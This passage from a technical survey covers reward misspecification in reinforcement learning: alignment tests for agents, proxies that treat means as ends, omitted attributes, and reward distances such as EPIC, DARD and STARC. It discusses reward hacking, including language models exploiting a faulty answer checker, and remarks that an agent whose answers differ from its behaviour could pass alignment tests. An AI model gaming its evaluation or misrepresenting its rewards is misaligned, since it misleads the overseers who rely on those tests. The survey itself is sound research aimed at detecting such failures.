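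In every state, the tester compares each optimal action with each worse one. For both actions, the tester works out how often the agent would encounter each feature, with discounting, if it took that action and then followed the human's best policy. The agent's reward is in the aligned set if its weights strictly favour the optimal action in every comparison, which rules out the all-zero reward. In the running example, the agent must value x above both y and z. Proxy B passes, proxy A fails because it ranks y above x, and proxy C fails because it ranks z above x. The tester can prepare these comparisons once and reuse them for any agent, without working out what that agent would do.

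The number of questions depends on what the tester can ask. In the table, k is the number of features and m is the largest number of states that can follow an action.

| Question to the agent | Use of the answer | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| What are your feature weights? | Gives the reward directly | 1 |
| What is your reward in this state? | Gives an equation for the weights | At most k |
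| How much do you value this state or action? | Gives the reward, and from it the weights | At most k(m + 1) |
| Which of these two trajectories do you prefer? | Narrows the range of possible weights | Logarithmic in the precision required |

A finite number of questions cannot establish exact alignment if we observe only the agent's actions. An agent that chooses a wrong action 1% of the time has a 37% chance of passing 100 checks in a row.

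The other tests avoid this problem by assuming that the agent is rational. Rationality alone excludes no policy, since every policy is optimal under the all-zero reward, but the assumption ties the agent's answers and behaviour to the same reward function, so a few answers reveal what the agent would do elsewhere. An agent whose answers do not match its behaviour could therefore pass the tests. Brown and colleagues regard the shared features as their biggest assumption.

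They also devised a test with only two queries that covers all environments with the same states and the same true reward, even if the available actions and their effects differ. The test first rescales the true reward and the agent's reward to run from 0 to 1, so that a difference in units doesn't make them look far apart. The tester then builds two artificial environments using gambles like those of von Neumann and Morgenstern. In each state, the agent can stay forever or take a gamble that leads permanently to either the best state or the worst. The chance of reaching the best state is slightly below the current state's rescaled true reward in one environment, where an aligned agent stays, and slightly above it in the other, where an aligned agent gambles. An agent that behaves this way in every state must have rescaled rewards close to the true ones, so the bound on reward errors limits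 its loss.

Suppose that x, y and z are states and the margin is 0.05, which corresponds to ε = 1 with γ = 0.9 on the rescaled rewards. The rescaled true reward of y is 0.9, so the tester offers the agent in y an 85% chance of x in one environment and a 95% chance in the other, and z otherwise. An agent with proxy B values y at only 0.1 and takes both gambles, so it fails. This verdict is correct for the wider family of environments, because if the only choice were between y and an even gamble on x or z, the agent would gamble, at a loss of 4 per step.

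Brown and colleagues state the theorem for environments with any discount factor γ, but the margin depends on γ, so the guarantee holds only for discount factors no higher than the one used to choose the margin. The proof also divides by the range of the agent's rewards, so it does not cover an agent that is indifferent between all states, and such an agent might pass the test by chance.

### How the tests performed

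Brown and colleagues tried the single-environment tests on gridworlds, in which an agent moves between the cells of a grid. In one gridworld, the reward was 50 for the goal, −1 for each ordinary cell and −50 for each water cell. Two preference questions were enough to verify any rational agent with the same features. One checked that the agent would rather reach the goal than cross more ordinary cells, and the other checked that it would rather cross ordinary cells than water.

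The researchers also generated random gridworlds and 50 misaligned agents. Questions about feature weights or trajectory preferences exposed every misaligned agent. Three tests that relied on the agent's actions were less accurate and sometimes passed a misaligned agent. One of these, which selected states where the best action was much better than the average action, needed more questions as the grid grew, even when the reward became no more complex.

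A driving simulation tested the harder case in which neither the human nor the agent can write down a reward. A program with a hidden reward stood in for the human and answered up to 100 questions about which of two trajectories it preferred. An algorithm then turned the answers into a test. The best tests reached 100% accuracy, and one used only six questions. However, a reward counted as aligned if it agreed with the hidden reward on the relevant questions from a pool of more than 1,000, so the experiment did not measure lost value directly.

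In a pilot study with real human preferences, accuracy was 72% on a sample designed to contain about equal numbers of aligned and misaligned rewards. The researchers supplied the preferences themselves and labelled a reward as aligned if its best trajectory looked reasonable. They acknowledge that this check can miss bad behaviour in states that a reasonable policy rarely reaches. ε-value alignment covers those states, so the pilot gives little evidence about the full criterion.

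### Treating means as ends

The bound on reward errors limits the loss in absolute terms. When the difference between the best and the worst policy is small compared with the rewards, a slight error can still make the agent miss everything it could have gained. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, construct an environment where this happens.

It has three states. The agent earns 0 in the common state, −1 at the instrumental goal, and a large reward M at the terminal goal. The terminal goal is what people want, and the instrumental goal is only a means to it. The agent can move or stay. An attempt to move from the common state to the instrumental goal succeeds with a small probability p. From the instrumental goal, the agent can move straight to the terminal goal, after which it returns to the common state. Its performance is the average reward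 per step over an unlimited run.

Let M = 100 and p = 0.01. An agent that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the common state for every step at each goal. It earns 99 per 102 steps on average, or 0.97 per step, the best possible average. The worst policy moves to the instrumental goal and stays there, earning −1 per step.

Suppose the proxy rewards the instrumental goal with 1 instead of −1 and is otherwise correct. Under this proxy, an agent that always moves earns 101 per round, or 0.99 per step, while an agent that stays at the instrumental goal earns 1 per step. An agent that optimises the proxy therefore stays there and gets the worst possible true return. The proxy's error was 2, on a scale from −1 to 100. Marklund and colleagues use a proxy reward of M/20, which would be 5 here and make staying even more attractive.

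The loss is 1.97 per step, within the 4 that the bound allows for an error of 2. But the agent can collect the large reward so rarely that the best and worst policies also differ by only 1.97, so the normalised regret is 1. A designer who judged the error against the range of rewards would think it negligible. Geometrically, the polytope is a very flat triangle, and a slight turn in the reward's direction is enough to make a different corner the farthest in that direction.

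The general theorem covers any proxy that is a weighted average of the true reward and the value of a state, apart from scaling and an added constant. A state's value here is the total reward, relative to the long-run average, that the best policy will collect from that state onwards. Optimising such a proxy leads to the worst policy, however small the weight on value, if M is large enough and p is small enough. The proof shows that with a 10% weight on value, an M above 900 and a p below 1/30 are enough. Potential shaping also rewards progress towards a goal, but it avoids this problem because it gives no extra reward for staying in the same state.

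Learning a reward from human choices can produce this kind of error. People comparing two short pieces of behaviour often consider what is likely to happen next, but the standard learning method assumes they judge only the rewards within each piece. Marklund and colleagues model people who consider the future when comparing single steps from the same state. With unlimited data that link all the states, the standard method learns each state's value instead of its reward. In the three-state environment with p = 0.01, optimising the learned reward produces the worst policy for any M above about 1.01. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, describes a method that estimates reward and value as separate functions from the same choices.

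Marklund and colleagues see the same pattern in an earlier experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The player has to climb a ladder to get a key, and an agent with a learned reward climbed to the top and stayed there. They expect this problem wherever an agent can visit highly rewarding states only rarely but can easily stay in unrewarding states that lead to them. But their theorem covers only the three-state environment, and they concede that learned rewards are unlikely to be exact mixtures of reward and value.

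### Leaving out what people care about

A proxy can also go wrong by omission. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a world with several attributes that people care about, while the proxy includes only some of them. They make these assumptions:

- People always prefer more of each attribute, and so does the proxy for each attribute that it includes.
- Resources are limited, and more of any attribute uses up more of them.
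- Each attribute has a lowest possible level.
- The agent pushes the proxy as high as it can go.

If the agent's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from its objective is at its lowest level in that state. If one were higher, the agent could reduce it and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the objective includes.

Their example is a content recommendation system. People care equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The best allocation is 5 of each, for a total of 20. Suppose the system starts with 1 each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 16. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. As the system shifts resources gradually and evenly, the true total first rises to 20, so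 early results would not warn the designers that it later falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement are at 7.1 each and the other two are at 0.

The loss in this example is limited because no attribute falls below 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that full optimisation can push true utility below any given level if an omitted attribute can fall far enough and if, roughly, a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or bad. The second condition holds, for example, if each attribute adds less and less utility per unit of resources as its level rises.

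Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt an economic model in which an agent divides limited effort among several aspects of quality, with diminishing returns to each. The agent cares partly about its evaluation and partly about the true objective. Wang and Huang prove that the agent falls short of the best possible result whenever the evaluation leaves out an aspect, but the theorem does not guarantee that the shortfall is large. Suppose there are two equally important aspects, the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it, and the evaluation covers only one. If the agent weights the evaluation and the true objective equally, it spends 80% of its effort on the evaluated aspect, and total quality is about 5% below the best possible. If the evaluation gets 90% of the weight, the shortfall is about 23%.

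Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The first is for the agent to leave all omitted attributes unchanged. Every gain under a suitable proxy is then a true gain, but it is hard to protect attributes that nobody has listed. The second is for people to keep updating the proxy so that it covers whatever currently matters most. This guarantees improvement only if the agent wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up. If the agent may waste resources, the safest course in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

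Another response is to specify more from the start. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) derive a minimum number of bits of information that a proxy must carry about the true reward to keep a highly capable agent above a chosen safety threshold. The minimum is the product of two factors. One grows as good outcomes become rarer. The other is 1 divided by the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. A designer who cannot predict which outcomes will be achievable has to identify many acceptable ones as fallbacks.

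This minimum depends heavily on the inputs. Suppose that rewards lie between −1 and 1, the safety threshold is 0.5, the benchmark for optimising an arbitrary reward is 0.01, and no outcome can be achieved with an average probability above one in a million. The minimum is then about 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes, which is easily manageable. Marklund and colleagues consider far more extreme cases, in which describing one outcome might take terabytes and the designer might need millions or billions of fallbacks.

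The theorem also assumes that the reward of one outcome reveals nothing about the reward of any other, but learning from examples depends on such connections. A second version allows groups of outcomes with identical rewards. Marklund and colleagues argue that this helps little if similar outcomes tend to be achievable in the same environments, because when the original outcome is unachievable, a fallback from the same group would tend to be unachievable too. They also prove that, under a mild condition, an agent that only weakly optimises some proxy with very little information can still improve on the best policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the true reward. This result does not guarantee a minimum size for the improvement.

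## Distances between reward functions

Brown and colleagues' bound on reward errors compares the proxy with the true reward number by number, so it depends on the units of both. Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences, also depends on the units. The true reward (10, 9, 0) is 13.5 away from its double, (20, 18, 0), which ranks all policies in the same way, but only 8 away from proxy B, which ranks some policies differently. Conversely, the rewards (0.01, 0.009, 0) and (−0.01, −0.009, 0) rank all policies in opposite orders, even though they are less than 0.03 apart.

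A reward distance should ignore differences that do not affect the policy ordering. Researchers usually look for a pseudometric, which is symmetric, can be 0 for two different reward functions, and satisfies the triangle inequality: the distance between two reward functions is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. The triangle inequality is useful when the true reward is hard to evaluate. If testers build a stand-in within 0.05 of the true reward, they can measure any number of proxies against the stand-in, and each measured distance will be within 0.05 of the proxy's distance to the true reward.

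The usual alternative is to train an agent on the proxy and measure its true return. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) object in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that this takes a lot of computation and can mislead. A good proxy looks bad if training fails, and a bad one looks good if its faults don't matter in the test environment. Suppose the designers rank three options x, y, z from best to worst, but the learned reward ranks them x, z, y. The agent chooses x, as the designers want, but if x later becomes unavailable, it chooses z, the worst option.

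### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues' own distance is called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. Its first step removes potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward. EPIC replaces R with a canonical form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

The lowercase letters stand for one particular transition, and the capitals for states and actions drawn independently from fixed distributions, such as uniform ones. E is the average over these draws. If m is the average potential, shaping changes the four terms by γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), γ²m − γΦ(s′), Φ(s) − γm and γm − γ²m. These changes sum to zero, so all shaped versions of a reward have the same canonical form.

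The second step takes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a chosen "coverage distribution" of transitions and computes the distance as √((1 − ρ)/2). Correlation does not depend on units, so the rewards need no separate rescaling, and the distance always lies between 0 and 1. With a single state and uniform distributions, the canonical form subtracts the average reward, which turns (10, 9, 0) into (3.67, 2.67, −6.33). The EPIC distance from the true reward is 0.09 for proxy A, 0.42 for proxy B and 0.996 for proxy C.

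Gleave and colleagues designed EPIC to require no knowledge of the transition rule, because an agent may later work in an environment that differs from its training environment. They compare two rewards for a small grid with a cliff. If every move succeeds, both rewards have the same best policy. If the agent can slip, the best policy under one of them takes a more heavily penalized route away from the edge. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27, which reflects this difference, while a test on the non-slippery grid could miss it.

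Gleave and colleagues also prove a regret bound. If an agent follows the best policy for the proxy, its regret is at most

16K · ‖R‖₂ · D / (1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance and ‖R‖₂ is the size of the true reward. The constant K describes coverage: no transition may be more than K times as likely under the best policies for the two rewards as under the coverage distribution. The bound shrinks to zero with the distance, but it is loose. For proxy A with uniform coverage, K is 3, and the bound permits a loss of more than 30 per step when no policy can lose more than 10.

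The distance was more informative in their maze experiment. Two learned rewards at distances of 0.036 and 0.069 from the true reward produced nearly expert agents, while two others at 0.57 and 0.78 produced poor agents. The pattern held in a second maze with the wall in a different place. Another reward, built to defeat the method, matched the true reward except near one remote spot, where it was higher than at the goal. Random behaviour seldom reaches that spot and expert behaviour almost never does, so the distance was only 0.017 with random coverage and below 0.0001 with expert coverage. An agent trained on this reward did badly. Using coverage from a mixture of the two behaviours raised the distance to 0.40.

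### DARD

EPIC's independence from the environment is a problem when the reward is a learned model. The canonical form uses the reward for moving from any state to any other, including moves that can never happen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. The training data contain nothing similar, so the model's output for this move is arbitrary, but it still enters EPIC's averages.

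Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, or DARD, changes the canonical form to

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)].

Here S′ is a state that can follow s, and S″ is a state that can follow s′, each drawn with its probability under the transition rule. Shaping still cancels, and the correlation step stays the same. Because S′ and S″ depend on the transition rule, DARD needs a model of the environment, though the model may be learned. The result is only meaningful if the environment stays much the same after testing.

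In a simulation with bouncing balls, Wulfe and colleagues took a shaped copy of the true reward and replaced its values on impossible transitions with noise. The copy's DARD distance from the true reward was 0, while its EPIC distance was 0.64. In a simulated robot arm, a reward learned from preferences was slightly closer to the true reward by EPIC than one learned by regression (0.165 against 0.182), although agents trained on the preference reward scored 33 and those trained on the regression reward scored 82. The DARD distances, 0.064 for the preference reward and 0.050 for the regression reward, matched the order of the agents' scores.

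DARD still includes some impossible transitions, because its last term pairs a successor of s with a successor of s′, and the second may be unreachable from the first. Wulfe and colleagues accept this as a small error. They also found DARD unsuitable where all nearby transitions have almost the same reward, as when a robot moves in tiny steps, because noise in the reward model then outweighs the real differences. They do not provide a regret bound.

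### STARC

EPIC and DARD remove shaping but leave redistribution over next states in place. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, remove both. They also observe that DARD's canonical form is not in general a shaped version of the original reward, so it is unclear whether it even ranks policies in the same way. STARC stands for Standardised Reward Comparison and is a family of distances. Each is computed in three steps:

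1. Apply a linear function c that maps all rewards differing only by shaping and redistribution to one representative.
2. Divide the representative by its length, unless it is zero.
3. Measure the distance between the two results.

The designer may choose among several functions c and several measures of length and distance. The most practical choice of c is Value-Adjusted Levelling, or VAL:

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)].

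The average is over the states S′ that can follow action a in state s, and V(s) is the expected return from s under a fixed policy, such as choosing at random. Averaging removes redistribution. Shaping lowers V(s) by Φ(s), so the two value terms cancel the shaping. The result is how much an agent gains by taking action a once and then following the fixed policy, compared with following that policy from the start.

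*STARC* (Skalse, 2025), a later summary of the paper, describes another choice of c, which treats rewards as points in a space and projects them at right angles onto the directions that affect the policy ordering. This gives the shortest representative and tighter regret bounds, but is hard to compute in practice. By contrast, VAL requires only sampled transitions and an estimate of V, both available wherever reinforcement learning is possible.

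### Soundness and completeness

To judge a reward distance d, Skalse and colleagues consider every pair of policies in which the proxy ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁. An optimiser could move from π₁ to π₂, and the true return might fall. The distance is sound if there is a constant U such that, for all these pairs,

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U · (max J − min J) · d,

where J is the true return. It is complete if there is a positive constant L such that at least one pair satisfies

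J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≥ L · (max J − min J) · d.

A further condition requires the distance to be 0 when both rewards are trivial. The constants may depend on the environment and the choice of distance, but not on the two rewards. Soundness means that a small distance guarantees low worst-case normalised regret. Completeness means that a large distance guarantees that some pair of policies has high normalised regret.

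The running example uses STARC with VAL, a uniformly random policy and Euclidean length. STARC then centres each reward on zero, scales it to length 1 and measures the distance between the two scaled rewards. If the angle between the centred rewards is θ, this distance is 2 sin(θ/2), which ranges from 0 to 2. In this environment, it is exactly twice the EPIC distance.

| Proxy | Angle to the true reward | STARC distance | Worst-case normalised regret | Normalised regret of the proxy's best policy |
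|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.4° | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.1 |
| B | 49.6° | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0 |
| C | 170.1° | 1.99 | 1.00 | 1 |

The worst pair for proxy A is "always x" and a mixture of 90% y and 10% z. Both score 9 under the proxy, but their true returns are 10 and 8.1. For proxy B, the worst pair is "always y" and a mixture of 10% x and 90% z. Both score 1 under the proxy, but their true returns are 9 and 1. By this criterion, proxy A is much closer to the true reward than proxy B, although fully optimising B loses nothing. The distance is useful to a designer who does not know where training will stop, but it overstates the risk of using B if the agent is certain to reach the best policy.

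Soundness follows from applying the argument behind the bound on reward errors to the standardised rewards. This shows that the loss under the standardised true reward is at most a constant times the distance. Multiplying by the length of c(R) then restores the original scale. That length is at most a constant times max J − min J, because both are norms on the same finite-dimensional space.

The argument for completeness uses the polytope of visit counts. STARC removes everything that does not affect the policy ordering, so a positive distance implies an angle between the two rewards when they are compared along directions within the polytope. The polytope also contains a small ball. Skalse and colleagues choose two policies at opposite ends of a diameter of this ball that have equal returns under the proxy. Their true returns differ more as the angle widens.

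This choice works only if the angle between the two rewards is at most 90 degrees. If the proxy is the negative of the true reward, policies that tie under one also tie under the other, so there is no loss between them. The published proof does not cover this case but is easy to fix. For wider angles, it can use the diameter along which the true return rises fastest. The proxy then ranks the worse end higher, and the loss is at least as large as the theorem requires.

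Any two distances d₁ and d₂ that are both sound and complete agree up to constant factors. Since d₁ is complete, L₁d₁ is at most the worst-case normalised regret. Since d₂ is sound, that regret is at most U₂d₂. Hence d₁ ≤ (U₂/L₁)d₂, and the same argument with the roles exchanged bounds d₂ by a multiple of d₁. Skalse and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect to improve substantially on STARC. The conclusion is right about which rewards count as close in the limit, but the theorems do not give the size of the constants, which a designer needs to know when deciding whether to accept a particular proxy.

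### Why EPIC's regret bound does not make it sound

EPIC's bound is proportional to the size of the true reward, ‖R‖₂, whereas soundness requires a bound proportional to max J − min J. These quantities can be very different. Suppose an agent moves between two rooms, and a fair coin decides the next room whatever the agent does. Both the true reward and the proxy give 100 for entering the first room and −100 for entering the second. The true reward also gives 1 for pressing a left button, while the proxy instead gives 1 for pressing a right button.

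The agent controls only the buttons, so the two reward functions rank all policies in opposite orders, and optimising the proxy gives a normalised regret of 1. But the room rewards, which both functions share, dominate the correlation, so the EPIC distance is only 0.005. The DARD distance is the same. Increasing the room rewards brings both distances arbitrarily close to 0 without changing the regret, so no constant U exists for either. STARC first averages over the coin toss, which removes the room rewards and leaves two opposite reward functions at the maximum distance of 2.

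EPIC's bound still holds here, because the agent loses only 1 per step and the bound allows more. Skalse and colleagues argue that normalised regret is more relevant, and in this case they are clearly right, because the room payments depend only on chance. They prove that EPIC is unsound in every environment. When each action has only one possible outcome, rewards on impossible transitions can have the same effect as the room payments.

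The same weakness appears in Marklund and colleagues' three-state environment, in which the proxy assigns a reward of 1 instead of −1 to the instrumental goal and leads to the worst policy. With uniform distributions, the EPIC distance between the two rewards is about 0.009. The STARC distance is about 1.7 out of 2 if the discount factor is close to 1. Most of the difference comes from the choice between leaving the instrumental goal and staying there.

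EPIC is not complete either. Skalse and colleagues give two reward functions that are zero except when the agent takes a particular action in a particular state. The first gives 1 if the agent then stays in that state and a tiny positive amount if it moves to a second state, while the other swaps these values. In any environment where the action can lead to either outcome, a policy does better under both reward functions the more often it takes that action in that state. In all other environments, both rewards are always zero. The policy orderings therefore match in every environment, but the EPIC distance is positive.

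Gleave and colleagues had already noted that no reward distance can give a lower bound on regret in arbitrary environments. If the next state is random regardless of the agent's actions, and rewards depend only on the state, all policies are equally good and no proxy can cause regret. STARC can give a lower bound because it is defined for one environment, so its guarantee does not carry over when the environment changes. EPIC's bound is weaker but applies to all environments that the coverage distribution covers adequately.

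### How well the distances predict regret

Skalse and colleagues compared the distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. Two independently drawn rewards are nearly always at right angles to each other, so they also moved from one reward towards the other in 16 steps to obtain pairs at many distances. For each pair, they averaged the normalised regret in both directions. The table gives the correlation of several distances with this average, using Euclidean length and distance throughout.

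| Distance | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| Plain Euclidean distance | 0.304 |
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
| STARC with VAL | 0.856 |

The choice of length and distance mattered about as much as the choice of canonical form. Measuring both by the sum of absolute values raised STARC's correlation to 0.873, while other choices lowered it to 0.707, even though all these versions are equivalent up to constants. One version of DARD reached 0.861, higher than STARC with Euclidean length. The best distance, at 0.876, removed only shaping but weighted transitions by their probability. Skipping the rescaling step reduced VAL's correlation to between 0.14 and 0.17, below that of the plain Euclidean distance.

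The experiment measured only the regret of fully optimised policies, whereas the theorems concern the regret of the worst pair of policies. Proxy B shows how much the two can differ. The correlations therefore support STARC as a practical predictor but do not directly test its guarantee.

In larger environments, testers have to estimate the distance from samples. Skalse and colleagues tried this on Reacher, a simulated robot arm with continuous states and actions. They used VAL and estimated V with a neural network.

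| Reward compared with the true reward | Estimated distance |
|---|---|
| Shaped copy of the true reward | 0.90 |
| True reward plus a second, less important target | 1.26 |
| Random reward | 1.38 |
| Negative of the true reward | 1.71 |

The order is as expected, but the first distance should be 0, and the last estimate is below the exact distance of 2. Skalse and colleagues suggest that the estimate adds up absolute values, so all noise counts as positive, but this does not explain why the last estimate is too low. Independent noise in the two rewards is a simpler explanation that fits both rows. It makes the rewards look unrelated, which pulls every estimate towards 1.41, the distance between rewards at right angles. A designer can use estimates like these to rank several proxies, but not to check whether a proxy lies within a fixed safety limit.

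### Later work with reward distances

Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) also address sampling in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*. A grid of 100 cells has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. In a test with eight states, they repeatedly calculated EPIC's canonical reward for one transition under random shaping, which should not change the result. The result stayed the same when all transitions were available, but its standard deviation was 2.84 with about a third missing and 7.36 with about 77% missing.

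Nyanhongo and colleagues' own distance, SRRD, adds further averages to the canonical form so that shaping largely cancels even when many transitions are missing. It has an upper bound on regret, and in their experiments it was better than EPIC and DARD at recognising rewards inferred from the same agent. They did not adopt STARC's approach because estimating V can take as much computation as training a policy, which direct comparison is meant to avoid. This is a real drawback, although VAL needs the value of only one fixed policy, and testers can choose a simple one.

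EPIC remains in use despite its theoretical faults. *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching* (2022) used it for training as well as testing, to find the skill whose reward is closest to a new task's reward. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) used it to score rewards produced by vision-language models. Fine-tuning brought these rewards closer to the true reward in every environment tested. Because EPIC is not sound, this result is evidence of improvement but does not guarantee low normalised regret. A survey, *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), considers such distances particularly suitable when the test data include the true rewards, because testers then don't need to train a policy.

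STARC's main theoretical use has been in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behaviour. Skalse names this use as one of the main reasons for developing STARC. Inverse reinforcement learning algorithms must assume a behavioural model, which describes how a person's choices depend on their reward. Common models assume that people act optimally, or that they make random mistakes but choose better actions more often. Real people deviate from these models, for instance by discounting the future inconsistently or by avoiding risk. In their 2024 analysis, Skalse and Abate ask whether a mostly accurate model is enough to infer a mostly accurate reward.

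One part of the analysis requires the inferred reward to rank policies exactly as the true reward does, and another allows it to lie within a given distance. In the running example, suppose that an algorithm assumes a person chooses each option with probability proportional to e to the power of its reward. If the person is more erratic, so that their choices reflect only half of each reward, the algorithm infers (5, 4.5, 0). The STARC distance from the true reward is 0, and the error is harmless. If the person instead has a habit of favouring y over the other options by an extra factor of about 7.4, the algorithm infers (10, 11, 0). This swaps x and y, so the inference fails the exact requirement, but the distance is only 0.17, which is within a tolerance of 0.2.

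## How the order-based and size-based criteria are connected

Unhackability rules out every reversal, however small, while a cardinal criterion limits how much true return an agent can lose. The size of the largest reversal connects the two. Suppose a search may move from one policy to another only if the move does not lower the proxy return. The largest permitted loss is the largest drop in true return that one such move can cause. If the agent can randomise freely and the true reward is not trivial, this loss is 0 exactly when the proxy ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward.

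In the running example, the proxy (10, v, 0) has the correct values for x and z but assigns y the value v instead of 9. For any v from 0 to 10, the largest permitted loss per step is the difference between v and 9. It is 8 when v is 1, as in proxy B, and falls to 0.1 when v is 8.9 and to 0.01 when v is 8.99. Unhackability fails in all three cases and holds only when v is exactly 9.

### Strict reversals and ties

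Skalse and colleagues suggested relaxing unhackability by counting a reversal only if the true returns of the two policies differ by more than ε. The worst-case regret behind STARC nearly equals the largest reversal, measured by this difference. However, Skalse and colleagues also count pairs of policies that tie under the proxy, because an optimiser may drift from the better policy to the worse one without changing its proxy return.

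For most proxies, ties make no difference once the agent can randomise. Proxy A's worst pair, "always x" and a mixture of 90% y and 10% z, ties at a proxy return of 9, so it does not count as a reversal despite its true loss of 1.9. Changing the mixture to 90.1% y and 9.9% z raises its proxy return to 9.01, which creates a reversal with a true loss of 1.891. Unless the proxy rates all policies equally, a slight change like this can always break a tie in favour of the worse policy, so the true losses from strict reversals can come arbitrarily close to the largest permitted loss.

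The constant proxy (0, 0, 0) is the exception. Like every trivial reward, it is unhackable with respect to any true reward, so it passes the relaxed test for every ε. But it permits every move, including the one from "always x" to "always z", which loses the entire range of 10. STARC reflects this danger: with Euclidean length, the constant proxy is at distance 1 from every non-trivial reward, because its standardised form is zero and cannot be rescaled to length 1. Its distance is therefore between those of proxy B (0.84) and proxy C (1.99).

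On finite sets of policies, ties can also make a useful proxy dangerous. Suppose the agent cannot randomise, the true reward is (10, 1, 0) and the proxy is (10, 10, 0). The proxy is unhackable and correctly ranks z last, but an agent that maximises it may choose y and lose 9 units of true reward. A designer who tests such a proxy for reversals should therefore also check it for ties.

### Why neither notion of "aligned enough" implies the other

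Skalse and colleagues remark that neither unhackability nor ε-value alignment implies the other, and two proxies from the running example prove it. The constant proxy is unhackable, but an agent trained on it may always choose z, and that policy is not ε-value aligned for any ε below 10 per step. Conversely, proxy A is hackable because it reverses the order of x and y, but the policy that maximises it is ε-value aligned for ε = 1.

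Even when ε is 0, meeting the size-based criterion does not guarantee that the proxy is unhackable. The policy that maximises proxy B is exactly aligned in the sense of Brown and colleagues, but proxy B is hackable once the agent can randomise.

The reverse failure, in which an unhackable proxy allows a large loss, is narrower. On the set of all policies, it can occur only when the proxy is constant, and designers can easily recognise and reject such a proxy. If both rewards are non-trivial, unhackability makes them equivalent, so optimising the proxy loses nothing. If the true reward is constant, all policies score equally under it, so there is again no loss.

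A limit on the largest permitted loss is stronger than a limit on the loss of the final policy. Moving from the truly best policy to the proxy's best policy is always permitted, so if no permitted move loses more than ε, the proxy's best policy has a regret of at most ε. The converse fails for proxy B, whose best policy has no regret although a permitted move can lose 8.

Even the stronger limit does not guarantee ε-value alignment when there are several states, because the loss from a rare starting state can be as large as ε divided by the probability of starting there.

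### Which pairs of policies count

Designers can also restrict the comparison to policies that matter in practice. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares only the proxy's best policy and a reference policy. It defines hacking as occurring when the proxy correlates with the true reward but the proxy's best policy has a lower true return than the reference policy. Leaving aside the correlation requirement, proxy B passes with any reference policy, proxy A passes if the reference policy's true return is at most 9, and proxy C passes only if the reference policy is worthless.

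Another option is to follow a single training run, as *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) does for language models that earn a reward whenever an automatic checker accepts an answer. The proxy is the probability that the checker accepts the answer, and the true reward is the probability that the answer is both accepted and correct. Suppose the proxy rises during training from 50% to 70% and then to 80%, while the true reward goes from 45% to 50% and back to 45%. The share of accepted answers that are wrong rises throughout, from 10% to 29% to 44%. Only the second step contains a reversal, because the true reward rises with the proxy in the first step but falls in the second. The largest permitted loss along this path is 5 percentage points, the drop in true reward from 50% to 45%.

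This approach avoids the impossibility theorem because a single path contains no open set of policies. But the result applies only to that path, and a different run with the same proxy might contain a much larger reversal.

### When a proxy gain guarantees a true gain

A small error in the reward gives a partial guarantee about order. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) considers tasks with a fixed number of steps H and no discounting. If the proxy and the true reward differ by at most d for every state and action, then for any two policies

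true gain ≥ proxy gain − 2Hd.

As in Brown and colleagues' bound, the reward errors can change each policy's return by only a limited amount, here Hd at most. Any proxy gain above 2Hd is therefore also a true gain, and reversals can occur only when the proxy gain is 2Hd or less.

For a single step, proxy A has a largest error of 1 and a threshold of 2. This threshold is nearly exact, because proxy gains of almost 1.9 can still come with a true loss. Proxy B's threshold of 16 is larger than any possible gain, although its reversals stop at proxy gains of 8.

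A designer could use the threshold as a stopping rule by accepting a new policy only if its proxy return exceeds the old policy's by more than 2Hd. Many small improvements would each be too small to pass, but the designer could compare the latest policy with the last accepted one instead of with its immediate predecessor.

### Reversals from a faulty model of the environment

Reversals can also occur when the reward is correct but the agent plans with an imperfect model of how its environment responds. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls two transition rules exploitable if some pair of policies has strictly opposite rankings under them. It calls such a pair a value inversion, and uses the same term when the opposite rankings come from two rewards instead of two models.

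The paper's main theorem is that if a set of policies contains an open set, two non-trivial value functions either order all its policies identically or have a value inversion. Skalse and colleagues' theorem about rewards is a special case. The general proof uses the fact that expected return is a ratio of polynomials in the policy's action probabilities. The behaviour of such a function in any small region determines its behaviour everywhere, so agreement within the region extends to all policies. As with rewards, restricting the agent to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not prevent value inversions.

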